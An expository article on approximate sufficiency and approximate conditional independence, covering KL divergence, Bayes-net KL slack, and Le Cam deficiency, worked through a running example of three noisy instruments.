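# Approximate sufficiency and approximate conditional independence, with error bounds

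## What do exact sufficiency and conditional independence require?

A sufficient statistic is a function of some data that keeps all the information the data carry about an unknown quantity, called the parameter. For example, to estimate the bias of a coin from a thousand tosses, one needs only the number of heads, not the order of the tosses. Conditional independence is a broader idea that applies to any three variables. X and Z are independent given Y if someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. A statistic is sufficient when the data and the parameter are independent given the statistic. R. A. Fisher introduced sufficiency in the 1920s and Jerzy Neyman refined it in the 1930s, according to the reference page *Sufficient Statistics*. Both conditions are relevant when people want to compress data without loss or explain a correlation by a common cause, and the theory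 of natural latents combines the two. In practice, both almost always fail slightly. The study of approximate sufficiency and approximate conditional independence is about measuring that failure and working out what one can still conclude.

A small example can illustrate most of the definitions. Let θ be a fair bit. Three instruments each measure θ, and each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others given θ. Let X = (X1, X2, X3) be the readings and S the number of ones among them.

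### Information and distance

The entropy of a variable X with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

which is the average number of bits it takes to specify X if the logarithm has base 2 (with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits). The bit θ has an entropy of 1. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, a graduate textbook, illustrate the formula with a guessing game. A variable takes four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8; its entropy is 1.75 bits, and a player who always asks about the likeliest remaining value needs 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. After one reading, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about θ remain.

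The KL divergence from P to Q,

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log P(x)/Q(x),

is the average extra code length that a person pays for using a code built for Q when the data follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P = Q. It is not symmetric. Take P to be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads: D(Q||P) is 1 bit while D(P||Q) is infinite. As Polyanskiy and Wu explain, a single tail rules out Q for good, whereas no run of heads ever quite rules out P.

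Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the product of their separate distributions:

I(X;Y) = D(P_XY || P_X P_Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

One reading carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about θ. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the average over z of the mutual information between X and Y when Z = z, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Conditioning can lower or raise mutual information. The first two readings agree with probability 0.82 and share 0.320 bits, all of it due to θ, so I(X1;X2|θ) = 0. If A and B are tosses of two fair coins and C records whether they differ, then A and C are independent, but given B each determines the other, so I(A;C|B) = 1 bit.

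Three variables form a Markov chain X→Y→Z when P(x,y,z) = P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y). That is the same condition as I(X;Z|Y) = 0, and it holds equally well with the arrows reversed. The readings give the chain X1→θ→X2. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing Y, whether randomly or deterministically, cannot add information about X. In the example, I(X;Z) = 0.320 and I(X;Y) = 0.531. To prove the inequality, expand I(X;Y,Z) in two orders, which gives I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since I(X;Z|Y) is zero, the gap between I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) is I(X;Y|Z). Similarly, passing P and Q through the same noisy channel cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

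Two further measures compare distributions by probability instead of code length. Total variation distance is

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. Between a fair coin and a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads it is 0.1. It also has a direct meaning for anyone who must decide from one observation whether P or Q produced it: the smallest achievable sum of the two error probabilities is 1 − TV. The squared Hellinger distance is

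Hel²(P,Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

which runs from 0 to 2 (some authors halve it), and for the same two coins it is 0.0101. Its advantage shows with repeated observations. For n independent copies it equals 2 − 2(1 − Hel²/2)ⁿ, while total variation has no formula so convenient. Polyanskiy and Wu also give the sandwich

Hel²/2 ≤ TV ≤ Hel·√(1 − Hel²/4).

After a hundred tosses, the squared Hellinger distance between the two coins has grown to about 0.80, so their total variation distance is between 0.40 and 0.80.

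Pinsker's inequality links the two families of measures. With D in nats,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D(P||Q)/2).

The divergence D from the 0.6 coin to the fair one is 0.0201 nats, so the total variation is at most 0.1003, and its true value is 0.1. The proof of this bound in Polyanskiy and Wu first reduces the problem to a single event E. By data processing, the divergence between P and Q is at least the divergence between two coins with heads probabilities p = P(E) and q = Q(E). A short integral shows that the divergence between the coins is at least 2(p − q)². Choosing the event with the largest gap between p and q gives the bound, and its constant is the best possible.

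There is no general upper bound on D(P||Q) in terms of total variation. If tails has probability zero under Q and one in a million under P, the total variation is one in a million, but D(P||Q) is infinite. On a finite set, however, D(P||Q) is at most 2·TV²/q nats, where q is the smallest probability of any outcome under Q.

### Three definitions that agree

Suppose the data X have distribution p_θ(x), and T = T(X) is a statistic. Fisher's definition makes T sufficient for θ if the distribution of X given T = t is the same for every θ. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators...*, point out that this is appealing because a person who has only the value of T can draw a new sample from that conditional distribution without knowing θ, and it will have the same unconditional distribution as X.

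The second definition is the Fisher–Neyman factorization: T is sufficient if there are functions g and h with

p_θ(x) = g_θ(T(x)) · h(x).

This version is the practical one, because it lets one read T off the likelihood formula instead of guessing it first. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) attributes its early study to Neyman in 1935 and its very general form to Halmos and Savage in 1949. The third definition requires that I(θ;X|T) = 0, or equivalently that θ→T→X is a Markov chain, for every prior distribution on θ.

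When X and θ take finitely many values, the equivalence is short enough to write out. Start from Fisher's definition. Since T is a function of X, p_θ(x) equals the probability that T takes the value T(x), times the probability of x given that value. The first factor depends on x only through T and can serve as g; the second does not involve θ and can serve as h. Going back, the factorization gives

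P_θ(X = x | T = t) = g_θ(t)h(x) / Σ g_θ(t)h(x′),

where the sum runs over all x′ with T(x′) = t. The factor g_θ(t) cancels, and θ disappears with it.

In the third definition, I(θ;X|T) is an average of KL divergences, each from the distribution of X given both T and θ to the distribution of X given T alone. KL divergences are never negative, so the average is zero only if every divergence with positive weight is zero. That happens when the distribution of X given T is the same for all values of θ with positive prior probability. Fisher's definition therefore implies that I(θ;X|T) is zero under every prior. Conversely, if I(θ;X|T) is zero under even one prior that gives every value of θ positive probability, Fisher's definition holds.

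Because T is computable from X, I(θ;X) = I(θ;T) + I(θ;X|T), and T is sufficient when the data processing inequality I(θ;T) ≤ I(θ;X) holds with equality. Bayesians often define sufficiency as the condition that the posterior distribution of θ given T matches the posterior given all the data. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) notes that this agrees with the classical definition whenever θ has finite dimension.

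The complete data set is always sufficient, but it provides no compression. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it compresses the data as far as possible without losing information about θ. Gayen and Kumar credit Lehmann and Scheffé with a convenient test: T is minimal sufficient if T(x) = T(y) exactly when the ratio p_θ(x)/p_θ(y) does not depend on θ.

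### The three readings

A string of readings with s ones has probability 0.9ˢ·0.1³⁻ˢ if θ = 1 and 0.1ˢ·0.9³⁻ˢ if θ = 0. Both expressions depend on the string only through s, so the factorization holds with h = 1 and S is sufficient. S is also sufficient under Fisher's definition. Given two ones, for example, the strings 110, 101 and 011 each have probability one third for either value of θ.

| Ones (S) | Probability if θ = 0 | Probability if θ = 1 | Ratio, θ = 1 to θ = 0 | Posterior chance that θ = 1 | Majority vote |
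|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 1/729 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 729 | 0.9986 | 1 |

S is also minimal. If T is any sufficient statistic, the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) equals g₁(T)/g₀(T) by the factorization, so T determines the ratio. The ratio takes a different value for each of the four values of s, so T also determines S. Polyanskiy and Wu give another check for sufficiency when the parameter has only two possible values. If the KL divergence between the two hypotheses is finite, a statistic is sufficient exactly when its KL divergence equals that of the full data. Here the divergence is 7.61 bits for both the full readings and S.

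The majority vote is not sufficient, because the distribution of the data given the vote still depends on θ. If the vote is 1, the probability that the readings were unanimous is 0.729/0.972, or three quarters, when θ = 1, and 0.001/0.028, or one in 28, when θ = 0. The vote does not distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one, though the two justify very different degrees of confidence. Merging them loses about 0.05 bits of information about θ on average.

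### How easily the exact conditions break

If the third instrument is recalibrated to err with probability 0.09 instead of 0.1, the joint distribution of θ and the readings moves by only 0.01 in total variation. But S is no longer sufficient, because among strings with two ones, 110 now has probability 0.308 if θ = 1 and 0.360 if θ = 0. Sufficiency would also fail at an error rate of 0.0999999. In both cases the minimal sufficient statistic changes from S, which has four values, to the pair (X1 + X2, X3), which has six. If the three instruments have error rates of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, all eight strings have different likelihood ratios, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the full set of readings.

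Conditional independence is also fragile because it requires a set of equations to hold exactly. A joint distribution of three bits X, Y and Z has seven free parameters, and independence of X and Z given Y imposes one equation for each value of Y. The distributions that satisfy both equations form a five-dimensional surface with zero volume in the seven-dimensional space, so almost any small change to one of them breaks conditional independence. The observed frequencies in a finite sample usually violate the equations too, even when the true distribution satisfies them.

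Larger samples do not help, as a classical theorem shows. An exponential family is a family of distributions of the form

p_θ(x) = Z(θ) exp[h(x) + w(θ)·f(x)],

where f(x) is a fixed list of functions of the data. The Bernoulli, Poisson and normal families are examples. For n independent observations the exponents add, so the sums Σ f(xᵢ) are sufficient, and there are as many of them at n = 1,000,000 as at n = 10. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem supplies the converse: under regularity conditions, and provided that all distributions in the family can produce the same set of values, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the sample grows. Darmois published a version in French in 1935, about a year before Pitman and Koopman, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes.

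The theorem needs the proviso about values. If the data are uniform between 0 and θ, the largest observation is sufficient at every sample size, yet the uniform family is not exponential. The theorem does not apply here because the range of possible data depends on θ. Jeffreys stated the result without the proviso, which made the converse false as written.

*A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) calls a fixed sufficient statistic "a demanding, global requirement on the family, met by few". Even a family that meets this requirement can fail it after slight contamination. For example, the sample mean is sufficient for normal observations with unknown mean θ and variance 1. If each observation instead has a 1% chance of coming from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance 9, the family is no longer exponential and no statistic of fixed dimension is sufficient, even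 though each observation's distribution has moved by less than 0.01 in total variation.

Gayen and Kumar discuss a heavier-tailed case, the Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and unknown centre and scale, where ordinary likelihood requires the entire sample. They note that the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares are enough if the analyst instead maximizes a certain alternative to the likelihood, so what counts as sufficient depends on how the data will be used.

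Anyone who relaxes the exact conditions therefore has to choose how to measure the error. It can be measured in bits, in probabilities, or by its effect on the quality of later decisions. Pinsker's inequality has no general converse, so an error can be negligible in probability but infinite in bits. It is harder to determine whether conclusions that follow from the exact conditions still hold approximately. If a proof uses ten conditional independences and each fails by ε, the conclusion might fail by 10ε, by something much larger than ε, or altogether.

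## How can the error be measured in bits?

For a single condition the measure is already at hand: the conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y), in bits, can serve as the error. Most arguments use several conditions at once, though, and a graph is a compact way to write them down. Draw arrows between the variables so that no path of arrows returns to its start, and call the variables with an arrow into Xᵢ its parents, pa(i). The graph states that

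P(x₁,…,xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | x_pa(i)),

which means that each variable depends on the ones before it only through its parents. For a distribution that does not quite obey the graph, the error is

D( P || Π P(xᵢ | x_pa(i)) ),

the KL divergence from the distribution to its own factorization. This is the KL slack of the graph. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a paper about when one model's hidden variables can be translated into another's, use it throughout: a distribution satisfies a graph to within ε if the slack is at most ε.

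### One term for each variable

Number the variables so that parents come before their children. The chain rule of probability writes any distribution exactly as a product of factors P(xᵢ | x₁,…,xᵢ₋₁). Put that product into the definition of the slack, and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

slack = Σ E[ log P(xᵢ | x₁,…,xᵢ₋₁) / P(xᵢ | x_pa(i)) ] = Σ I(Xᵢ; Rᵢ | X_pa(i)).

Here Rᵢ is the set of earlier variables that are not parents of Xᵢ. The second equality follows from multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(rᵢ | x_pa(i)). The fraction becomes P(xᵢ, rᵢ | x_pa(i)) divided by P(xᵢ | x_pa(i))·P(rᵢ | x_pa(i)), and the average of its logarithm is the conditional mutual information by definition. No term can be negative, so the slack is zero only if every independence in the list holds.

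In *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection*, Cowell (2013) used this identity to argue that two supposedly rival ways of learning a graph from data are the same. One method tests for conditional independence and adds an arrow wherever independence is rejected. The other searches for the graph with the best overall fit. If the order of the variables is fixed and no data are missing, giving Xᵢ a new parent reduces the KL divergence by exactly the quantity the independence test measures.

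Cowell also discusses finite samples, where the estimated slack is positive even if the true slack is zero. When independence holds, 2N times the estimate in nats follows roughly a chi-squared distribution, where N is the number of observations. For two binary variables given a third, the distribution has two degrees of freedom and a mean of 2, so with a thousand observations, sampling noise alone produces an average estimated slack of about 0.001 nats, or 0.0014 bits.

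Two small graphs matter most below. Both contain a latent Λ, a variable added to a model to explain the observed variables X₁ and X₂.

In the graph X₁←Λ→X₂, take the order Λ, X₁, X₂. Λ has no variable before it and X₁ has only its parent, so neither contributes to the slack. X₂ comes after X₁, which is not its parent, so the slack is I(X₁;X₂|Λ). This is the error in saying that Λ explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. In the graph X₁→X₂→Λ, only the last variable, Λ, contributes, and the slack is I(X₁;Λ|X₂). This is the error in saying that X₂ alone carries all the information about Λ.

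In the example of the three noisy instruments, let Λ be the bit θ that they measure. The first slack is zero. The second is 0.211 bits, because someone who has seen the second reading can still learn that much about θ from the first. If we drop θ and draw no arrows between the three readings, the slack is 0 + 0.320 + 0.411 = 0.731 bits, with one term per reading. A code that treats the readings as independent fair coins uses 3 bits per triple, which is 0.73 more than the best code's average of 2.27.

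Reversing an arrow sometimes leaves the slack unchanged. For example, X₁→X₂→Λ and X₁←X₂→Λ have the same slack, since P(x₁)P(x₂|x₁) and P(x₂)P(x₁|x₂) both equal P(x₁,x₂). *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* proves this for Markov chains of any length. The slack can also be small when some of the graph's arrows are unnecessary. Three independent coin flips satisfy every graph on three variables with zero slack.

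### When one variable should be a function of another

The same definition covers the condition that X determines Y. Wentworth and Lorell write this condition as the graph Y←X→Y, which states that two copies of Y are independent given X. Because the copies are always equal, they can be independent given X only if Y is constant once X is known, so the condition holds exactly when X determines Y.

If X does not quite fix Y, the true distribution gives both copies the value y with probability P(x,y), while the factorization draws the copies separately and gives that outcome probability P(x)P(y|x)². The slack is therefore

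Σ P(x,y) log [ P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y|x)²) ] = Σ P(x,y) log 1/P(y|x) = H(Y|X).

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, arrive at the same measure from database theory, where a rule such as "the postcode determines the city" is called a functional dependency. They treat a table as a uniform distribution over its rows and note that H(Y|X) = I(Y;Y|X), which makes functional dependencies a special case of conditional independence. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, ten of which share a postcode. If the city is misspelled in one of those ten and the rest of the table has no errors, the error is 0.01 × 0.469, or about 0.005 bits.

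If someone guesses the likeliest value of Y given X, the probability that the guess is wrong is also at most H(Y|X) in bits. Every other value has a probability p of at most one half, so its entropy term p log₂ 1/p is at least p, and summing these terms gives the bound. For example, H(θ|S) is 0.138 bits, where S is the number of ones, and the best guess of θ from S is wrong with probability 0.028.

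The converse depends on how many values Y can take, so a rule that almost always works can still have a large error in bits. Suppose a guess of Y from X is wrong with probability p, and Y has M possible values. By Fano's inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu derive from data processing, H(Y|X) is at most h(p) + p log(M − 1) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. For example, if Y is a string of 100 bits, the guess is right 99% of the time, and all the other strings are equally likely when it is wrong, then H(Y|X) is about 1.08 bits.

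### The distance to exact independence

It may seem arbitrary to compare P with its own factorization when some other distribution that satisfies the graph might be closer. In fact none is. Suppose that X and Y are independent given Z under Q, so Q(x,y,z) = Q(z)Q(x|z)Q(y|z). Write P as

P(z) · P(x|z) · P(y|z) · [ P(x,y|z) / (P(x|z)P(y|z)) ]

and take the average of log P/Q under P. The result is

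D(P||Q) = D(P_Z||Q_Z) + E_z D(P_X|z||Q_X|z) + E_z D(P_Y|z||Q_Y|z) + I(X;Y|Z),

where E_z is an average over z with the probabilities that P gives it. Q appears only in the first three terms. They are never negative, and all of them vanish when Q copies P(z), P(x|z) and P(y|z). So the smallest possible D(P||Q) is exactly I(X;Y|Z), and the nearest conditionally independent distribution is P(z)P(x|z)P(y|z). The same argument works factor by factor for any graph. Cowell states the general result, and Wentworth and Lorell prove it as a rule for transferring a factorization from one distribution to another.

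*Robustness of Fixed Points of Quantum Channels* (2024) states that, in the classical case, a distribution with small conditional mutual information is close to a Markov chain. By Pinsker's inequality, if I(X;Y|Z) is ε nats, some distribution with exact conditional independence is within √(ε/2) of P in total variation.

*Robustness of quantum Markov chains* (Ibinson, Linden and Winter, 2006) reviews the classical proof of the equality and shows that the equality fails for quantum states. For these states, the conditional mutual information is only a lower bound on the divergence to the nearest Markov state. The divergence can be much larger, and the gap can depend on the dimension of the system.

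### Sufficiency to within ε bits

Exact sufficiency corresponds to the graph θ→T→X, whose slack is I(θ;X|T), so the natural relaxation is to say that a statistic T of the data X is sufficient to within ε bits if

I(θ;X|T) ≤ ε.

There are three ways to read this number. The first is as lost information, I(θ;X) − I(θ;T).

The second concerns forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities for θ and incurs a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability assigned to the true value. Under this log loss, the best forecast is the posterior distribution, and its expected loss is H(θ|X) given the data and H(θ|T) given only the statistic. The difference is H(θ|T) − H(θ|X) = I(θ;X|T). For a particular data set x, the expected regret from using only T(x) is the KL divergence from the posterior given x to the posterior given T(x), and ε is the average of these regrets.

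The third is about simulation. A person who knows only T can draw new data from P(x|T), the distribution of X given T averaged over θ. Let P̃_θ be the distribution of the new data when the parameter is θ. Then I(θ;X|T) equals the average of D(P_θ||P̃_θ) over θ.

For the three instruments and a fair prior on θ, the losses are as follows.

| What one keeps | Bits about θ | Bits lost (ε) |
|---|---|---|
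| Number of ones, S | 0.862 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 0.816 | 0.047 |
| First two readings | 0.742 | 0.120 |
| First reading only | 0.531 | 0.331 |

To four decimal places, S carries 0.8624 bits and the vote 0.8157, a difference of 0.0467. Here the vote, a single bit computed from all three readings, carries more information than two of the readings together.

A forecaster who knows only the vote always gives the winning side a probability of 0.972. After a narrow majority, which happens 27% of the time, the correct probability is 0.9, and the regret is 0.084 bits. After a unanimous result, the correct probability is 0.9986, and the regret is 0.033 bits. The weighted average, which is the vote's loss, is again 0.047 bits.

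The fragility of exact sufficiency looks much less serious when the error is measured in bits. Recalibrating the third instrument to an error rate of 0.09 makes S insufficient, but continuing to use S loses only 0.0002 bits of information, less than 1/200 of the loss from using the majority vote.

Tolerating a small error can also save a lot of memory. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, study codes that let one approximately reconstruct the distribution of n independent observations. They average the error over a prior on the parameter, and measure it either in total variation or as a KL divergence from the reconstructed distribution to the true one. For a distribution on finitely many outcomes with d free parameters, storing the exact counts takes about d log n bits. Hayashi and Tan show that about (d/2) log n bits are enough, with an error that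 vanishes as n grows. For a million coin tosses, that means roughly 10 bits plus a constant instead of 20. This works because a million tosses determine the coin's bias only to within about one part in a thousand, so the exact count is far more precise than the estimate it supports. They also prove that (d/2) log n is essentially the minimum, even if the error need not vanish.

### The prior and the average

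I(θ;X|T) depends on the prior. If θ = 1 has a prior probability of only 0.01, the vote loses 0.015 bits instead of 0.047, but the share of information lost rises from about 5% to 24%, because all three readings together now carry just 0.061 bits about θ. If the prior puts all its probability on one value of θ, even a useless statistic loses nothing. An error of 10 bits at a parameter value with a prior probability of one in a million adds only 0.00001 bits to ε.

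Taking the supremum of I(θ;X|T) over all priors removes the dependence on the prior. For fixed instruments, the loss is a concave function of the prior. In the example it is also symmetric between θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the fair prior is the worst one and the supremum is 0.047 bits. When θ and X take finitely many values, a minimax argument shows that the supremum equals the largest KL divergence, over all θ, between the real data and data simulated from T by the best simulator. The supremum accounts for the worst parameter value but still averages over the data.

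Averaging over the data can also hide large errors. Consider a statistic that reports all three readings but is blank at random 5.4% of the time. It loses 0.054 × 0.862 = 0.047 bits on average, the same as the majority vote. The vote's regret never exceeds 0.084 bits, but the regret from a blank is always more than half a bit, and nearly one bit when the readings are unanimous. ε guarantees only a Markov bound, that the probability of the regret exceeding c bits is at most ε/c. With ε = 0.047, the regret can exceed half a bit at most about 9% of the time.

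Simulating the readings from the majority vote alone has a similar effect. If θ = 1, all three instruments read 0 with probability 0.001, but the simulation produces that result with probability 0.020, about twenty times too often. The overall divergence is small because the event is rare in the real data. An analyst whose decisions depend on such events needs a measure tied to those decisions, such as Le Cam deficiency, which takes the worst case over θ and measures error in total variation.

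A bound derived from information in bits can also overstate the error. For the majority vote, ε is 0.0324 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the joint distribution of θ, the vote and the readings is within a total variation distance of 0.127 of the factorized distribution, in which the vote is exactly sufficient. The actual distance is 0.039.

### Why use KL divergence?

The main advantage of measuring error in bits is the chain rule, which splits the error of a whole graph exactly into one term per variable. A bound on the total slack therefore bounds every term, and bounds on the terms add up to a bound on the total. Under suitable conditions, the slacks of different graphs can also be added, so one can take a proof written for the exact case and track the errors through it. These sums don't include a factor for the number of values the variables can take. The coding interpretation also gives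 the total a meaning outside the proof. A slack of 0.731 bits, for example, is the extra storage needed for each triple of readings if one ignores their common cause.

However, KL divergence is not a distance. It is asymmetric, so the order of its arguments can change which distribution is nearest. Let P be the joint distribution of X and Y when both are copies of one fair bit, and let Q be any distribution under which X and Y are independent. D(P||Q) is smallest when Q makes X and Y separate fair coins, which gives 1 bit. D(Q||P) is infinite unless X and Y always agree under Q, and independent variables that always agree are constants. The nearest Q in this order therefore makes both bits 0 with certainty, or both 1.

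The divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality either. Take three coins whose chances of heads are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.21 bits from the first to the second and 0.86 bits from the second to the third, but 2.33 bits from the first to the third, more than twice the sum. Polyanskiy and Wu also warn that two distributions can approach the same limit without the divergence between them tending to zero. For example, two coins with chances of heads 1/n and 2⁻ⁿ both approach a coin that never lands heads as n grows, but the divergence from the first to the second tends to 1 bit.

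The KL slack avoids the last problem, at least for variables with finitely many values. It compares P with a product built from P itself, which gives positive probability to everything that P does, so the slack is always finite and changes continuously with P. The minimum property also partly makes up for the lack of a triangle inequality. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of repeated die rolls that are weakly correlated under the true distribution P but independent and fair under a simple model Q. If D(P||Q) is at most ε, the rolls are independent under P to within ε, because P's own factorization is at least as close to P as Q is. The argument requires Q to satisfy the graph exactly. If Q satisfies it only approximately, even a tiny admixture of strongly dependent data can make the slack under P far larger than the sum of D(P||Q) and the slack under Q.

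## How can the error be measured by the decisions it spoils?

The error in bits is the extra log loss that a forecaster incurs, on average over a prior, by using a statistic instead of the full data. A doctor choosing a treatment faces a different loss, and may have no prior to average over. In 1964 Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of error that covers all decisions with bounded losses and needs no prior.

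Le Cam theory compares statistical experiments. An experiment is a family of distributions P_θ on one set of outcomes, with one for each value of θ. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, describes a physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14. The physicist can count the disintegrations in two hours, or measure how long a million disintegrations take. These are two experiments about the same parameter, although one produces a whole number and the other a length of time. A statistic also defines an experiment. In the example of the three noisy instruments, the majority vote is an experiment with two outcomes.

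In the early 1950s, David Blackwell introduced an order that ranks experiments by their usefulness for making decisions. A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a loss L(θ,a) for each action a. A decision rule chooses an action, possibly at random, after seeing the outcome, and its risk at θ is its expected loss when θ is the true value. Experiment E is more informative than F if, for every decision problem and every rule based on F, some rule based on E has no higher risk at any θ. Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when F is a garbling of E, meaning that one can simulate F's outcome by processing E's outcome, perhaps randomly, without knowing θ.

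Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. If the task is to guess θ, the majority vote is wrong with probability 0.028 and the first two readings with probability 0.1, since they disagree 18% of the time and then leave only a coin toss. The order reverses if a wrong guess carries a loss of 1 and declining to guess carries a loss of 0.02. Someone with the vote should then always decline, for a loss of 0.02. Someone with the two readings can guess when they agree and decline otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0136. Neither experiment is therefore more informative than the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that checking for a garbling gives only a yes or a no, whereas deficiency gives a number.

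### Deficiency and epsilon-sufficiency

Let P_θ be the distributions of experiment E and Q_θ those of F. The Le Cam deficiency of E relative to F is

δ(E,F) = inf_K sup_θ TV(K P_θ, Q_θ).

Here K is a randomization, a rule for turning an outcome of E into a simulated outcome of F, and K P_θ is the distribution of the simulated outcome. K cannot depend on θ, and we measure the error at the θ where it is largest.

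The best way to simulate the vote from the first two readings is to report their common value if they agree and toss a coin otherwise. This gives the correct value of θ with probability 0.9, whereas the real vote does so with probability 0.972, so the deficiency of the two readings relative to the vote is 0.072. The deficiency of the vote relative to the two readings is 0.013.

A statistic T is ε-sufficient if its deficiency relative to the full data X is at most ε. Someone who knows only T can then produce artificial data whose distribution is within ε of the real one in total variation, whatever θ is. With finitely many outcomes, setting ε = 0 gives Fisher's definition of sufficiency.

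The Le Cam distance makes the comparison symmetric:

Δ(E,F) = max{δ(E,F), δ(F,E)}.

Anyone who has X can compute a statistic T from it, so one of the two deficiencies is zero and Δ equals the deficiency of T. The distance between the vote and the first two readings is 0.072. Two different experiments can be at distance zero. For example, n normal observations with unknown mean and variance 1 are equivalent to their average, because the average is sufficient.

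To prove the triangle inequality, take a third experiment G with distributions R_θ. Let K simulate F from E, let J simulate G from F, and apply one after the other. Then

TV(JK P_θ, R_θ) ≤ TV(JK P_θ, J Q_θ) + TV(J Q_θ, R_θ) ≤ TV(K P_θ, Q_θ) + TV(J Q_θ, R_θ).

The last step holds because passing two distributions through the same randomization cannot move them further apart. Taking the worst θ and then the best K and J gives δ(E,G) ≤ δ(E,F) + δ(F,G). The same argument bounds δ(G,E), so the inequality also holds for Δ. The error of a chain of simulations is therefore at most the sum of the errors of its steps.

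### The randomization criterion

Le Cam's main theorem connects simulation with decisions. It states that δ(E,F) ≤ ε exactly when, for every loss between 0 and 1 and every rule based on F, some rule based on E has risk at most ε higher at every θ.

One direction is easy. Suppose K simulates F from E with error at most δ, and let ρ be any rule based on F. Someone with an outcome of E can apply K and then use ρ on the simulated outcome. For fixed θ, let ℓ(y) be the expected loss of ρ when the outcome is y. Since ℓ lies between 0 and 1,

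Σ ℓ(y)[K P_θ(y) − Q_θ(y)] ≤ Σ⁺ [K P_θ(y) − Q_θ(y)] = TV(K P_θ, Q_θ) ≤ δ,

where Σ⁺ adds up only the outcomes that the simulation produces too often. The left side is the increase in risk.

The converse needs a minimax argument, and van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a short version for finite sets. Imagine a game in which Alice chooses a randomization K, and Bob chooses a prior π and a loss L(θ,y) between 0 and 1 for announcing the outcome y. Alice pays Bob

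Σ π(θ) Σ L(θ,y)[K P_θ(y) − Q_θ(y)],

where the sums run over θ and y. This is the risk of announcing a simulated outcome minus the risk of announcing a real one. If rules based on E can always come within ε of rules based on F, then for each choice of π and L Alice has a reply that keeps the payment to at most ε. The minimax theorem then gives her a single K that does so against everything Bob might choose. One of Bob's options is to put the whole prior on one θ and set the loss to 1 for outcomes that K produces too often and 0 for the rest. The payment is then exactly TV(K P_θ, Q_θ), so this distance is at most ε for every θ.

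The minimax theorem applies because the payment is linear in K and in the products π(θ)L(θ,y), which form a convex set. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) uses the same idea for general outcomes and finitely many values of θ. It proves that the deficiency equals the largest amount by which the best expected payoff with F can exceed the best with E, over all priors and all payoffs between 0 and 1. If losses instead run from −1 to 1, the increase in risk can reach 2δ. Van Rooyen's statement multiplies the deficiency by the largest absolute loss, so it needs an extra factor of 2 when losses take both signs.

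Mariucci lists a definition of sufficiency in terms of decisions alongside Fisher's and the Bayesian one. A statistic is sufficient in this sense if every decision rule has an equally good counterpart that uses only the statistic. The criterion shows that this definition and Fisher's stay equivalent when one relaxes both by the same ε.

### How deficient is the majority vote?

Since the number of ones, S, is sufficient, simulating the three readings from the vote is as hard as simulating S. The obvious method is to draw S from its conditional distribution given the vote under the fair prior. For θ = 1, the table compares this method with the best one; the case θ = 0 is symmetric.

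| Ones (S) | True probability | Drawn from P(S given vote) | Best simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.262 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

The total variation error is 0.039 for the obvious method and 0.0194 for the best one. When the vote is 1, the best simulator produces three ones with probability 0.730, two with probability 0.249 and one with probability 0.021. Strings with a single one contradict the vote, but they make up 2.7% of real data when θ = 1, and the obvious method produces too few of them.

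A decision problem shows that no simulator can do better. Let a wrong guess of θ have a loss of 1 and declining to guess a loss of 0.028. Someone who knows only the vote has an expected loss of 0.028 whether they guess the winning side or decline. Someone who knows S can guess only when the readings are unanimous and decline otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.001 + 0.270 × 0.028 = 0.0086. The difference is 0.0194, so by the easy half of the criterion, the deficiency is at least 0.0194.

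The same method gives the deficiency of other statistics relative to all three readings.

| What one keeps | Bits lost, fair prior | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| All readings, but blank 5.4% of the time | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| First two readings | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| First reading only | 0.331 | 0.072 |

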